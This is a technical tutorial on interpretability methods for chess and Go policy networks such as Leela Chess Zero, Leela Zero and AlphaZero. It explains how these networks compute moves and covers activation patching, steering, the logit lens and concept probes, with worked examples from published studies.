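# Finding and Editing Concepts Inside Game-Playing Policy Networks

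## What a policy network computes and what an edit changes

A policy network is a neural network that takes a position in a game and outputs a probability for every possible move. The strongest Go programs use policy networks, as does Leela Chess Zero, one of the two strongest chess engines. These networks learn the game through training, which sets millions of numerical weights. Whatever a network has learned about trapped pieces or captured stones is somewhere in the calculation that those weights define. To try to find it, researchers record the network's intermediate values and look for ones that correspond to a particular move, a feature of the board or a plan. They then overwrite those values during the calculation and measure how the move probabilities change. Board games suit this work because the rules are exact and a strong engine can usually check which move was right.

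### One position, layer by layer

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a position from a tournament game between the two leading chess engines, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish. Leela, playing Black, pushed a pawn from b5 to b4, trapping White's rook on b3. The paper's CF-240M network, which has 243 million weights, gives this push a probability of 37 percent, more than any other move.

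CF-240M is a transformer, the design that also underlies large language models. A language model processes text as a sequence of word fragments, and the chess version processes the 64 squares instead. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents the later form of the design, in which the input for each square is a list of twelve numbers, one for each type of piece on each side. A 1 marks the piece that stands on the square, and the rest are zeros. The encoding distinguishes the mover's pieces from the opponent's and turns the board to face the player to move. So the list for b5 marks one of the mover's pawns, the list for b3 marks an enemy rook, and the list for b4, which is empty, has twelve zeros. The input also includes each square's lists for the seven preceding positions.

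The network then multiplies each square's input by a matrix to get 1,024 numbers per square. Numbers like these, which the network recomputes for every position, are called activations. The entries of the matrix are weights, which stay the same once training has ended. Fifteen layers follow. Each has an attention step, in which every square receives a mixture of information from other squares, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each square's numbers separately. Both steps add their results to a running set of activations called the residual stream. After every layer, the stream still holds 1,024 activations for each of the 64 squares, or 65,536 in total. This grouping by square often makes sense to a chess player. Monroe and Chalmers found that most of the units that carry out attention link squares a bishop's, knight's, rook's or king's move apart, and that one unit in the first layer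 always draws on the square of the opponent's queen.

The last few layers, which make up the policy head, turn the stream into one raw score per move, called a logit. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, set out the calculation for an earlier Leela transformer, which has 15 layers and 768 activations per square. The head computes two vectors for each square, one for the square as a starting point and one for it as a destination. The logit of a move is the product of the matching pair:

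$$z_{b5 \to b4} = \mathbf{s}_{b5} \cdot \mathbf{t}_{b4}$$

Each pair of starting and destination squares has a logit, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 logits, with some extra computation for pawn promotion. The program sets the logits of illegal moves to minus infinity, and the softmax function converts the others into probabilities. The logit of b5–b4 depends only on the final activations of those two squares, so changing the activations of h8 after the last layer cannot affect it, though changing them several layers earlier can, because attention may carry the effect to b5 or b4.

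When Monroe and Chalmers removed White's pawn from b2, the trap no longer worked, and the probability of b4 fell from 37 to 4.76 percent. This change to the input shows that the output depends on the pawn, but it doesn't show which layer and which square's activations represent the rook's lack of escape. Finding that out requires a change inside the network.

Much of the work on Go concerns an older design, the convolutional network, in which the activations form a stack of board-shaped grids called channels. For the Go version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used 17 input grids. Sixteen mark the stones of the two players over the last eight turns and one gives the colour to move. A convolution computes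 each new value from a 3 × 3 patch of the grids below it, with the same weights at every point of the board. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, write the step from one layer to the next as

$$\mathbf{z}^{l} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{z}^{l-1} + g^{l}(\mathbf{z}^{l-1})\right)$$

where $g^l$ consists of two convolutions and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The old activations carry over and the layer adds to them, so a convolutional network of this type has a residual stream as well. AlphaZero's chess network has 20 such layers of 256 channels, or 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations after each. Leela Zero, an open-source Go program and a separate project from Leela Chess Zero, has up to 40 layers of 256 channels on a 19 × 19 board, which makes 92,416. Its policy head outputs a logit for each of the 361 points and one for passing.

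Silver and colleagues remarked that Go suits convolutions better than chess does. The rules of Go are local and the same all over the board, while a queen can cross the chessboard in one move. With two 3 × 3 convolutions per layer, information travels at most two points per layer in any direction, whereas attention can link opposite corners in one layer. The difference shows in playing strength. When Monroe and colleagues tested two Leela networks of nearly equal size without search, the transformer reached an Elo rating of 2374 and the convolutional network 2096.

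Some chess networks are designed to predict the moves of human players. Maia is a set of convolutional networks of this kind, each trained on games from one rating band. Its newest version, Maia-3, uses transformers, the largest of which correctly predicts the human's move in 57.1 percent of test positions. Other networks, such as Allie, take a list of the moves so far and continue it, much as a language model continues a sentence. Their input doesn't include the board, so they must compute any internal representation of it from the moves.

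### Training on search, and studying without it

AlphaZero's network has a policy head, which outputs move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$, and a value head, which predicts the game's result $v$. Given a position $s$, the network computes $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The weights start as random numbers, and the training data come from games the program plays against itself.

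Before each move in those games the program runs a search called Monte Carlo tree search, which explores future positions in a series of simulations (800 per move in AlphaZero's training). Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play. At every step it takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\, p(a \mid s)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result predicted for the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of those simulations, $N(s)$ is the total for the position, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The policy thus weights candidate moves at what *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) calls "first glance". A move with a low policy probability can still get more simulations if its results are good, and a favoured move gets fewer if its results are bad.

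The share of simulations that began with each move becomes the target for the policy head. If 480 of 800 began with the same move, its target is 60 percent. The target for the value head is the final result $z$, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. With $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ for the search shares, Silver and colleagues adjust the weights to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c' \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

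The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second, the cross-entropy, is smallest when $\mathbf{p}$ equals $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the third penalises large weights. The improved network then guides the search in new games, which yield better targets. As *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out, the policy target is available as soon as the search on a move ends, but the value target is available only when the game ends.

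Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe the same two targets for Leela Chess Zero in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. However, they and Jenner and colleagues examined a Leela transformer that its developers had trained on search results from an earlier network, rather than on games it generated itself. In either case, a policy probability predicts the share of search a move would receive. The 37 percent for b4 is therefore not Black's estimated chance of winning, which CF-240M's value head puts at 40.3 percent, with a 54.1 percent chance of a draw.

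Most studies of these networks turn search off and take the policy from a single run of the network. With search on, the engine's choice would depend on hundreds of runs on different positions, and an edit would affect every run. Turning search off also suits the aims of the research. Jenner and colleagues wanted to study algorithms that arise within the network, and search is an algorithm added from outside. McGrath and colleagues wanted to study the intuitive side of chess play and left it to search to determine the truth about a position.

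A policy network can play strong chess without search. According to Jenner and colleagues, a bot that uses only a Leela policy has held ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. AlphaZero's policy is much weaker. Monroe and Chalmers give it an Elo of 1620 and report that it solves 61 percent of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 2347 and 93.5 percent for CF-240M. Results obtained without search apply to the network's immediate output, and search might correct or amplify the effect of an edit.

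### Measuring how the probabilities move

Softmax raises the number $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Take a position with four legal moves, and an edit whose only effect on the logits is to add 2 to the third.

| Move | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
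|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 64% | 2 | 41% |
| B | 1 | 24% | 1 | 15% |
| C | 0 | 9% | 2 | 41% |
| D | −1 | 3% | −1 | 2% |

All four probabilities change even though only one logit does. The ratios among A, B and D stay the same. A is 2.7 times as likely as B before and after the edit, and about 20 times as likely as D. A drop in a move's probability is therefore weak evidence that an edit acted on that move, because the edit may only have raised another move's logit.

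Percentages also make edits hard to compare across positions, since a move at 98 percent has little room to rise and a move at 2 percent little room to fall. Many studies use log-odds instead, the logarithm of a move's probability divided by the probability of everything else:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If an edit adds 2 to a move's logit and leaves the others alone, the move's log-odds rise by exactly 2, whatever they were before. Jenner and colleagues report that an edit in one of their look-ahead experiments lowered the log-odds of the best move by 1.88 on average. A fall of that size divides the odds by $e^{1.88}$, or about 6.6. A move at 50 percent has odds of 1 to 1, which fall to 0.15 to 1, or a probability of 13 percent. The same change takes a move from 90 percent to 58, and from 10 percent to under 2. Removing the b2 pawn from Monroe and Chalmers's position lowered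 the log-odds of b4 by about 2.5.

A move's log-odds still depend on the logits of the other moves. In the table, move A's log-odds fall by 0.94 even though its logit stays at 2. For comparing two particular moves, the difference between their logits is cleaner because no third move can affect it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a study of language models, notes that this difference equals the log-odds between the two. For A and C, it falls from 2 to 0.

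Sometimes the question is how far an edit disturbed the whole distribution. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With $P$ for the probabilities before the edit and $Q$ for those after, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_a P_a \ln \frac{P_a}{Q_a}$$

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For the four moves it is 0.27, or 0.38 with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged, so researchers have to state which distribution comes first. An edit that makes the best move more likely can have the same KL divergence as one that makes it less likely. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares several measures and recommends the logit difference, partly because it can reveal components that make the correct answer less likely.

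### Reading activations and editing them

In this field, a concept is a property of a position or plan that can be defined without reference to the network. McGrath and colleagues treat it as a function that assigns a number to every position, for example 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. "White's rook is trapped" would also qualify, given a precise rule for what counts as trapped. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from the network's activations. In its simplest form it computes $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{z} + b$, a weighted sum of the activations $\mathbf{z}$ plus a constant. Researchers fit $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ on positions where they know the concept's value, then test the probe on other positions.

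Probing only reads activations, so it doesn't change the move probabilities. A probe that detects trapped rooks with high accuracy shows that the information is available at the layer it reads, but not whether later layers use it to choose a move. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers make an edit, which is any deliberate change to activations during a run. They run the network up to a chosen layer, change some of the activations, and let the remaining layers continue from the changed values.

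Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with those it computed on another position. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise choosing two inputs that differ in one key respect, such as the b4 position with and without White's pawn on b2. A researcher would run the network on the board without the pawn and save the activations, then run it on the board with the pawn while overwriting the activations of one square at one layer with the saved ones. If the probability of b4 then dropped well below 37 percent, the overwritten activations were necessary for the original output. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results if the push depends on two facts that the network stores in separate places. Corrupting either fact would remove the move, but restoring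 only one of them on the other board would not bring it back.

Ablation removes an activation's contribution by setting the activation to zero, to its average over many positions, or to its value on an unrelated input. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zero, which has no special meaning for an activation. Ablation is less specific than patching between matched positions. Ablating the activations of b3 would remove the information that a rook is there along with the information that it is trapped, so a change in the output could come from losing either.

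Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations in order to push the move probabilities one way. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, divide the procedure into picking a concept, computing a vector that captures its direction among the activations, and adding that vector at specific layers. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the original set of activations, $\mathbf{v}$ the direction and $m$ the strength, the edited activations are

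$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + m\mathbf{v}$$

With only two activations, $\mathbf{h} = (3, 1)$, adding the direction $(1, 0)$ with a strength of 2 gives $(5, 1)$. One can also ablate a direction by subtracting the activations' component along it. For a direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length one, the formula is $\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{d}(\mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{h})$, which turns $(3, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$ for the same direction. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) counts this as a form of steering too and calls it projection steering.

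These edits change a network's activations during a single run and leave its weights unchanged, so their effects end with that run. Fine-tuning, which trains the weights further, affects every later run. Ostermann and colleagues regard the reversibility of activation edits as a main attraction of steering.

Steering can be mathematically equivalent to changing a network's weights. A layer typically multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector, the bias. *Why Steering Works* (2026) shows that adding $m\mathbf{v}$ on every run is equivalent to changing that bias. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, however, states that weights can absorb the removal of a direction but not a constant addition. The two statements are compatible if "weights" in the second means only the matrix, since a matrix cannot produce a constant that is independent of its input. In board-game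 networks, the squares usually share one bias, so changing it shifts all of them equally and cannot reproduce the steering of a single square. Patching is even less like a weight change, because the values it inserts come from a new run on another board each time.

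## Reading the output layer and decoding the layers before it

The policy head is the easiest part of a policy network to understand, because it consists of only a few operations. In Leela Zero these are so simple that one can work out much of what they do from their weights, without running the network on a position. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) examines the policy head of the 40-layer version, then applies it to the activations of earlier layers to see which moves would score highest at each layer. Sandmann and colleagues later applied the same method to Leela Chess Zero's earlier layers.

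### The policy head of Leela Zero

Leela Zero copies the design of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) list four operations in its policy head: a 1 × 1 convolution, a normalisation, a ReLU and a linear layer.

The 1 × 1 convolution treats each point of the board separately. At the point $(i,j)$ it takes the values $x_c$ of the 256 channels and computes two weighted sums:

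$$f_k(i,j) = \sum_{c=1}^{256} w_{k,c}\, x_c(i,j), \qquad k = 0, 1$$

The same 512 weights apply at every point, so the result is two board-sized grids, which Du calls feature 0 and feature 1. The normalisation rescales and shifts each grid, and the ReLU follows. The linear layer then computes each of the 362 logits as a weighted sum of all 2 × 361 = 722 values, using about 261,000 weights.

When Du plotted the linear layer's weights, they looked like two identity matrices side by side. An identity matrix copies each input to the matching output, so the logit of a move is roughly its value in feature 0 plus its value in feature 1, each multiplied by a constant. Around 700 of the layer's 261,000 weights therefore largely determine the logits of the 361 board moves. Du took this as one sign that the network uses its parameters inefficiently. The design does not tie the logit of a point to the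 values at that point, so the layer could have learned to score a corner move from values in the centre.

Feature 1 lines up with the board, but feature 0 is shifted down by one row. The linear layer corrects for this by sending each value in feature 0 to the logit of the point one row above. The top row of feature 0 therefore corresponds to no point on the board, and feature 0 has no values for the board's bottom row, which feature 1 still covers.

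The pass move explains the shift. A pass is not tied to any point, and how good it is depends on the whole position, but the layers below the head can represent it only in board-shaped grids. The pass logit has its own 722 weights in the linear layer. Du arranged them as two boards and found that the logit comes mainly from the top row of feature 0. The shift keeps that row free, so that values for moves on the first line do not interfere with the pass logit.

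An edge is a reasonable place for such information, since players use the edges less than the rest of the board. They use the corners even less, and Du could not explain why the network had not learned to use those instead. It is also unknown how the network computes the merit of passing and moves that information to the top edge. Information can travel at most two points per layer, so it needs at least nine layers to get there from the bottom row.

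In the convolution that produces the two features, channel 24 has the largest positive weight for feature 0, and channel 166 has the largest for feature 1. To find out what these channels contain, Du looked at their activations on example boards. In the last layer, channel 166 resembled the policy, with high values at the best moves, and channel 24 resembled channel 166 shifted down one row. Other channels with positive weights also highlight good moves, while channels with negative weights mark illegal moves, which lowers the logits of those moves.

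### A prediction about passing

Feature 1 also contributes to the pass logit, though weakly and unevenly. Its weights are largest on the third row from the bottom. This has no obvious purpose in Go, but it implies that high values on that row should make the network more likely to pass. Because feature 1 resembles the policy, it should have high values on that row when the most promising moves are there.

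Du constructed an artificial position of this kind and compared it with the same position in three other orientations. Rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change which moves are good, and the network gave essentially the same probabilities to the board moves in all four orientations. But the probability of passing was about two to three times as high in the predicted orientation as in the others. If passing is unlikely to begin with, this corresponds to a rise of 0.7 to 1.1 in its logit.

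Du called the result "a clear victory of interpretability". The prediction came from the weights and would have been hard to make any other way. The symmetry of Go is also a good control, since no fact about the game could explain the difference. But the evidence is a single set of four boards. If some unrelated asymmetry in the network had caused the difference, the predicted orientation would still have scored highest one time in four.

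The test also changes the input instead of editing activations directly. Turning the board changes activations throughout the network, and any of them might affect the pass logit. An edit could isolate the proposed cause by running the network on the predicted orientation, lowering the values of feature 1 on the third row for the pass calculation only, and checking whether the extra probability disappears.

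### The value head

The value head takes the same 256 channels as input. A 1 × 1 convolution combines them into a single grid, a linear layer turns this grid into 256 numbers, and a second linear layer combines those into one. A tanh function then maps the result to the range from −1 to +1. Du worked backwards through the weights and found that 6 of the 256 numbers raise the predicted value and 49 lower it. The other 201 have weights below one ten-millionth.

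The numbers that raise the value draw on points in a checkerboard pattern on the grid, and those that lower it draw on the same pattern shifted by one column. Points in one pattern thus count as evidence for the player to move, and points in the other as evidence for the opponent. This accounted for the checkerboards that Du had often seen in the network's activations. Researchers had seen such patterns in image networks and traced them to operations that skip points or merge neighbouring ones. Leela Zero has no such operations, and the origin of its checkerboards remains unexplained.

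The weights of the value head's convolution are spread across many channels, so no single channel stands out as channels 24 and 166 do in the policy head. Weights are also much harder to interpret further from the output. A channel in the middle of the network affects a move only through many later layers, each with its own ReLUs, so its weights don't translate directly into an effect on a logit.

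### The logit lens

Another way to study earlier layers is to apply the policy head to them directly. This is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced for the language model GPT-2. In a game-playing network it has four steps:

1. Run the network on a position up to a chosen layer.
2. Skip all the layers after it.
3. Feed the activations into the policy head as if they came from the last layer.
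4. Convert the resulting logits into probabilities and compare them with the network's actual output.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, express the method as a formula. If $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ stands for the activations that enter layer $\ell$, and $F_k$ for what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, the network's output is

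$$\text{logits} = \mathrm{head}\Big(\mathbf{h}_\ell + \sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k(\mathbf{h}_k)\Big)$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero:

$$\text{lens}_\ell = \mathrm{head}(\mathbf{h}_\ell)$$

It therefore amounts to ablating everything the later layers add.

Suppose a head reads the logit of move A from one activation and the logit of move B from another. Partway through the network, the two activations are (1, 2). The later layers add (3, −1), making them (4, 1), so the network gives A a probability of 95 percent. The lens applies the head to the earlier activations and gives B a probability of 73 percent.

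The output layer may not be able to decode earlier layers. As nostalgebraist points out, a network could rotate its activations at every layer and still compute the same output. The earlier activations would hold all the information, but in a form the output layer couldn't decode. Two features of transformers make this less likely. Each layer adds to the existing activations, so leaving them unchanged is the easiest thing for it to learn. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. In GPT-2, the decoded predictions moved gradually towards the final one, from nonsense or shallow guesses in the early layers to better guesses in later ones.

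The lens has access to more of the relevant activations in a board-game network than in a language model. A language model predicts the next word from the activations at a single position, and earlier positions influence that prediction only through attention. Leela Chess Zero's policy head uses all 64 squares at once. Sandmann and colleagues note that the lens therefore has access to every activation at a layer that contributes to the move.

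### Decoding Go positions

Du applied Leela Zero's policy head after each of the 40 layers, numbering them from 0 as Sandmann and colleagues do. The shape of the position was recognisable even at layer 0, although the probabilities were far from the final policy. By layer 10, on two example boards, the points with the highest values were already close to those with the highest values in the final policy, though a good deal of noise remained.

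To measure the overall trend, Du calculated the KL divergence between each layer's decoded policy and the final policy, averaged over 50 random boards from real games. The decoded policy did not become very similar to the final one until after layer 30. The network's leading candidate moves can therefore appear in the decoded policy long before the full distribution is close to the final one.

The decoded board at layer 0 separates empty points from occupied ones, but this may only reflect which moves are legal, since the input marks every stone. The layer 10 result is more informative because the input doesn't mark good moves.

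Du also followed channel 166 by itself through the network. At layer 0 it was active only on empty points. To compare its values with the policy, Du had to choose a scale, because doubling all the logits makes a distribution sharper without changing the order of the moves. Du fitted one scaling factor per layer, and did the same for the average of all 256 channels to check that the fitting itself didn't produce the match. Channel 166 still had a low divergence from the policy.

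Du concluded from these results that information about a point mostly stays at that point from layer to layer, and that information in a channel mostly stays in that channel. Exceptions include the channels that sit one row too low. Some channels also change their role partway through the network. Since a ReLU follows every layer, a layer can clear a channel by adding large negative numbers to it, and later layers can then use it for something else.

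### Adapting the lens to Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero needs a modified lens because of where it applies layer normalisation. This operation takes the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of one square, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. It then multiplies the result by learned scales $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ and adds learned biases $\boldsymbol{\beta}$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{h}) = \boldsymbol{\gamma} \odot \frac{\mathbf{h} - \mu}{\sigma} + \boldsymbol{\beta}$$

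where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. Most recent language models normalise only the copy of the activations that an attention or feed-forward step reads, and leave the residual stream alone. The ordinary lens then needs just the final normalisation and the output layer. Leela Chess Zero normalises the stream itself after every step:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathrm{LN}(\alpha\mathbf{h} + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathbf{h})), \qquad \mathbf{h}'' = \mathrm{LN}(\alpha\mathbf{h}' + \mathrm{FeedForward}(\mathbf{h}'))$$

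Here $\alpha$ is a constant of about 2.34. The 15 layers apply 30 normalisations in total, and the activations after the first layer have been through only two of them. The policy head was trained on activations that have been through all 30.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps to zero in every layer after the chosen one, but keep the normalisations. Each normalisation uses its learned scales and recomputes the mean and standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the constant $\alpha$. The activations for all 64 squares then go through the unchanged policy head.

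Sandmann and colleagues removed the biases $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ along with the later layers' other contributions, because the biases are constants that those layers add. Keeping them would also be reasonable, since they may help to convert activations into the form that the head takes as input. The choice made little difference, as keeping the biases changed the share of chess puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

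In one puzzle that illustrates the method's output, Black can force checkmate by sacrificing a knight on g3 with check. White's h-pawn has to capture the knight, and Black then mates with a rook on h6.

| Decoded after | Knight to g3 (correct) | Queen to g1 | Rook to h6 | Most likely move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 6.5% | 9.2% | 0.0% | Queen to f2, 24.0% |
| Layer 0 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% | Queen takes e5, 23.4% |
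| Layer 3 | 7.6% | 6.5% | 0.1% | Queen takes d2, 26.0% |
| Layer 6 | 26.7% | 22.7% | 2.6% | Knight to g3 |
| Layer 9 | 19.0% | 49.0% | 9.4% | Queen to g1 |
| Layer 11 | 39.1% | 22.4% | 28.3% | Knight to g3 |
| Layer 12 | 28.0% | 2.7% | 51.7% | Rook to h6 |
| Layer 13 | 49.2% | 2.1% | 9.6% | Knight to g3 |
| Full network | 87.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | Knight to g3 |

At the input stage, no square has received information from any other, and the decoded policy mostly favours queen moves, regardless of what they achieve. In the early layers, it mostly favours captures. By layer 9, its top move is a queen check that loses the queen for nothing. The correct move ranks first at layer 6, then loses and regains the lead twice before the final layer.

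### Playing strength by layer

To measure how well the decoded policies play chess, Sandmann and colleagues had them play each other. Every pair played 400 games from 200 standard openings, and each policy always chose its most probable move. The researchers anchored the ratings to a Leela policy from earlier work, which they fixed at 2292. They also ran the policies as bots on Lichess.

| Decoded after | Tournament Elo | Lichess rapid rating |
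|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 617 |
| Layer 2 | 730 | 669 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 | 954 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 1008 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 1072 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
| Full network | 2268 | 2237 |

Strength rises from 609 Elo after the first layer to 2268 for the full network. It rises quickly up to layer 5, slowly from there to about layer 11, and then very steeply. The last three layers account for 60 percent of the gain between the input and the output. The final layer alone adds 598 points, and a player with that advantage should score about 97 percent against the weaker one.

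These ratings are best used to compare the layers. The Lichess bots could play only against other bots, and the weakest repeatedly played the same few opponents. The full network's rapid rating of 2237 is also well below the 2600 that another bot reached with a Leela policy alone, even though Jenner and colleagues describe that bot's network as slightly smaller and probably somewhat weaker. When Sandmann and colleagues sampled moves from the policies' probabilities, the full network's rating dropped to 1367, but the layers still ranked in nearly the same order.

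Sandmann and colleagues also compared the decoded policies with the final one on 10,000 positions from games between chess programs. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of moves, 0 when they agree on half the pairs, and −1 when they disagree on every pair. The typical value was negative in the early layers and stayed low until about layer 12, where it rose sharply. The decoded policies were about as spread out in the early layers as in the late ones. So the chess network's policy gives some moves clearly higher probability than others at every stage, and later layers reorder the moves rather than sharpen a vague version of the final policy.

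Some positions are exceptions. In a small share of positions, even the earliest layers give a high probability to the move the network ends up choosing. In others, the correct move has the highest probability in a middle layer but not in the final output. A later section covers those cases.

### What the lens can miss

Training fits the policy head only to the last layer's activations, so when the lens decodes an earlier layer badly, the information may be absent or in a form that the head can't read. Either could explain the steep rise in strength over the last three layers. The Elo of 993 at layer 5 measures that layer combined with this particular head, and a different decoder might get stronger play from the same activations. The slow rise across the middle layers also doesn't prove that those layers do little, since Jenner and colleagues found that edits there can strongly affect the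 network's choice of move.

This problem does occur in language models. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens fails to produce plausible predictions for several of them. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the word fragment the model had just read. Belrose and colleagues also found that the way a model represents information drifts from layer to layer, so activations far from the output differ systematically from those the output layer normally receives.

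Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $\mathbf{b}_\ell$ for each layer, which translate its activations into the form used at the end:

$$\text{tuned lens}_\ell = \mathrm{head}(A_\ell \mathbf{h}_\ell + \mathbf{b}_\ell)$$

The trained lens predicts the model's output much better than the plain lens does, because it is trained to match that output. Sandmann and colleagues decided against it because they wanted to find layers that disagree with the final output, and the training penalises such disagreement. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a study of language models, prefers the plain lens because a trained decoder may learn things that the model itself does not use, whereas the plain lens adds no training. In that study, the plain lens was a strong predictor of where steering works.

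A lens built from the policy head, however accurate, can detect only information that the head uses. In Leela Zero, the head reduces the 256 values at each point to two weighted sums, which turns the 92,416 activations after a layer into 722 numbers. The lens misses any information that does not affect those sums. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) gives the same warning for Maia-3, the chess network trained to imitate human players, where the lens misses anything outside the directions that the head uses to score starting and destination squares.

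Litman's study also shows how to check the lens against edits. Maia-3 takes a player's rating as part of its input, so researchers can vary the skill of the player it imitates without changing any weights. Litman ablated each of the model's 128 attention units in turn, recorded how much the logit of a chosen move changed, and used these effects to calculate the average depth of the units that mattered for the move. For knight moves that attack king and queen at once, this depth increased by 0.88 layers as the rating went from 700 to 2500. The logit lens showed a similar trend, with the logit of such a move taking more layers to reach 75 percent of its final value at higher ratings. The agreement supports both measurements, since the lens does not involve ablating individual units.

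Later layers may not use a move that the lens can read at an earlier layer. The activations it reads remain in the residual stream, so they contribute to the final logits unless later layers cancel or outweigh them. As with a probe, only an edit can show whether those layers also use the information to compute their own contributions. Belrose and colleagues tested this for the tuned lens by finding the directions that most affected its predictions and ablating them in the language model. The model's output tended to change disproportionately, so the lens was largely reading information that the model used. Other ways of looking at activations can mislead in the same way. In Leela Zero, Du noticed channels that seemed to play out a capturing sequence move by move, but they had no causal role in the network's decision about that sequence.

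## Testing for named concepts with trained classifiers

The logit lens shows which moves a layer favours, but not whether the layer contains information about a pinned knight or a threat of checkmate. Researchers look for such concepts by training a probe to predict each one from the network's activations. McGrath and colleagues did this for about 200 chess concepts in AlphaZero, in a study released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2022. Other groups probed Go and Hex networks at about the same time.

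### Fitting a probe

The procedure has six steps:

1. Define the concept by a rule that a program can apply to any position, such as "the player to move is in check".
2. Use the rule to label a large number of positions.
3. Run the network on each position and record the activations after every layer.
4. Fit a separate classifier for each layer, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
5. Test the classifier on positions that played no part in the fitting.
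6. Repeat the procedure on a control, such as the raw input or random labels, and compare the scores.

For a concept with a numerical value, such as the difference in material, McGrath and colleagues used the plain weighted sum, $g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b$. For a yes-or-no concept, the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the sum into a probability:

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b)$$

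A sum of 2 gives a probability of 88 percent, and a sum of −2 gives 12 percent. If $c_n$ is the concept's true value in position $n$, the fitting procedure looks for the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(g(\mathbf{z}_n) - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + \lambda|b|$$

The first term is the average squared error. The second adds up the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so the probe uses only a small fraction of AlphaZero's 16,384 activations per layer. Without this penalty, a probe with so many weights could fit accidental patterns in its training positions. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, and the researchers chose it using a separate set of positions.

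Every fact about a position follows from the input, so no layer can add information about the board. A powerful enough classifier could work out from the raw input whether a knight is pinned. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers it is given, so if it fails on the input and succeeds at layer 8, the first eight layers have made the concept easier to read. Random weights can also do this to some degree, because they spread the input over many more numbers, so researchers also run the probe on an untrained network.

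### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an engine whose programmers wrote its chess knowledge by hand. These concepts include scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats and the position as a whole. The researchers programmed another 116, including forks, pins, passed pawns and whether a player can capture the enemy queen.

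The positions came from 100,000 games in a database of human chess. Probes for numerical concepts had 100,000 training positions and 30,000 test positions. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers balanced the positive and negative examples, which left at least 50,363 training positions. They scored the numerical probes with

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m \big(c_m - g(\mathbf{z}_m)\big)^2}{\sum_m \big(c_m - \bar{c}\big)^2}$$

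which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always outputs the average value $\bar{c}$. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. An accuracy of 90 percent thus becomes 0.8.

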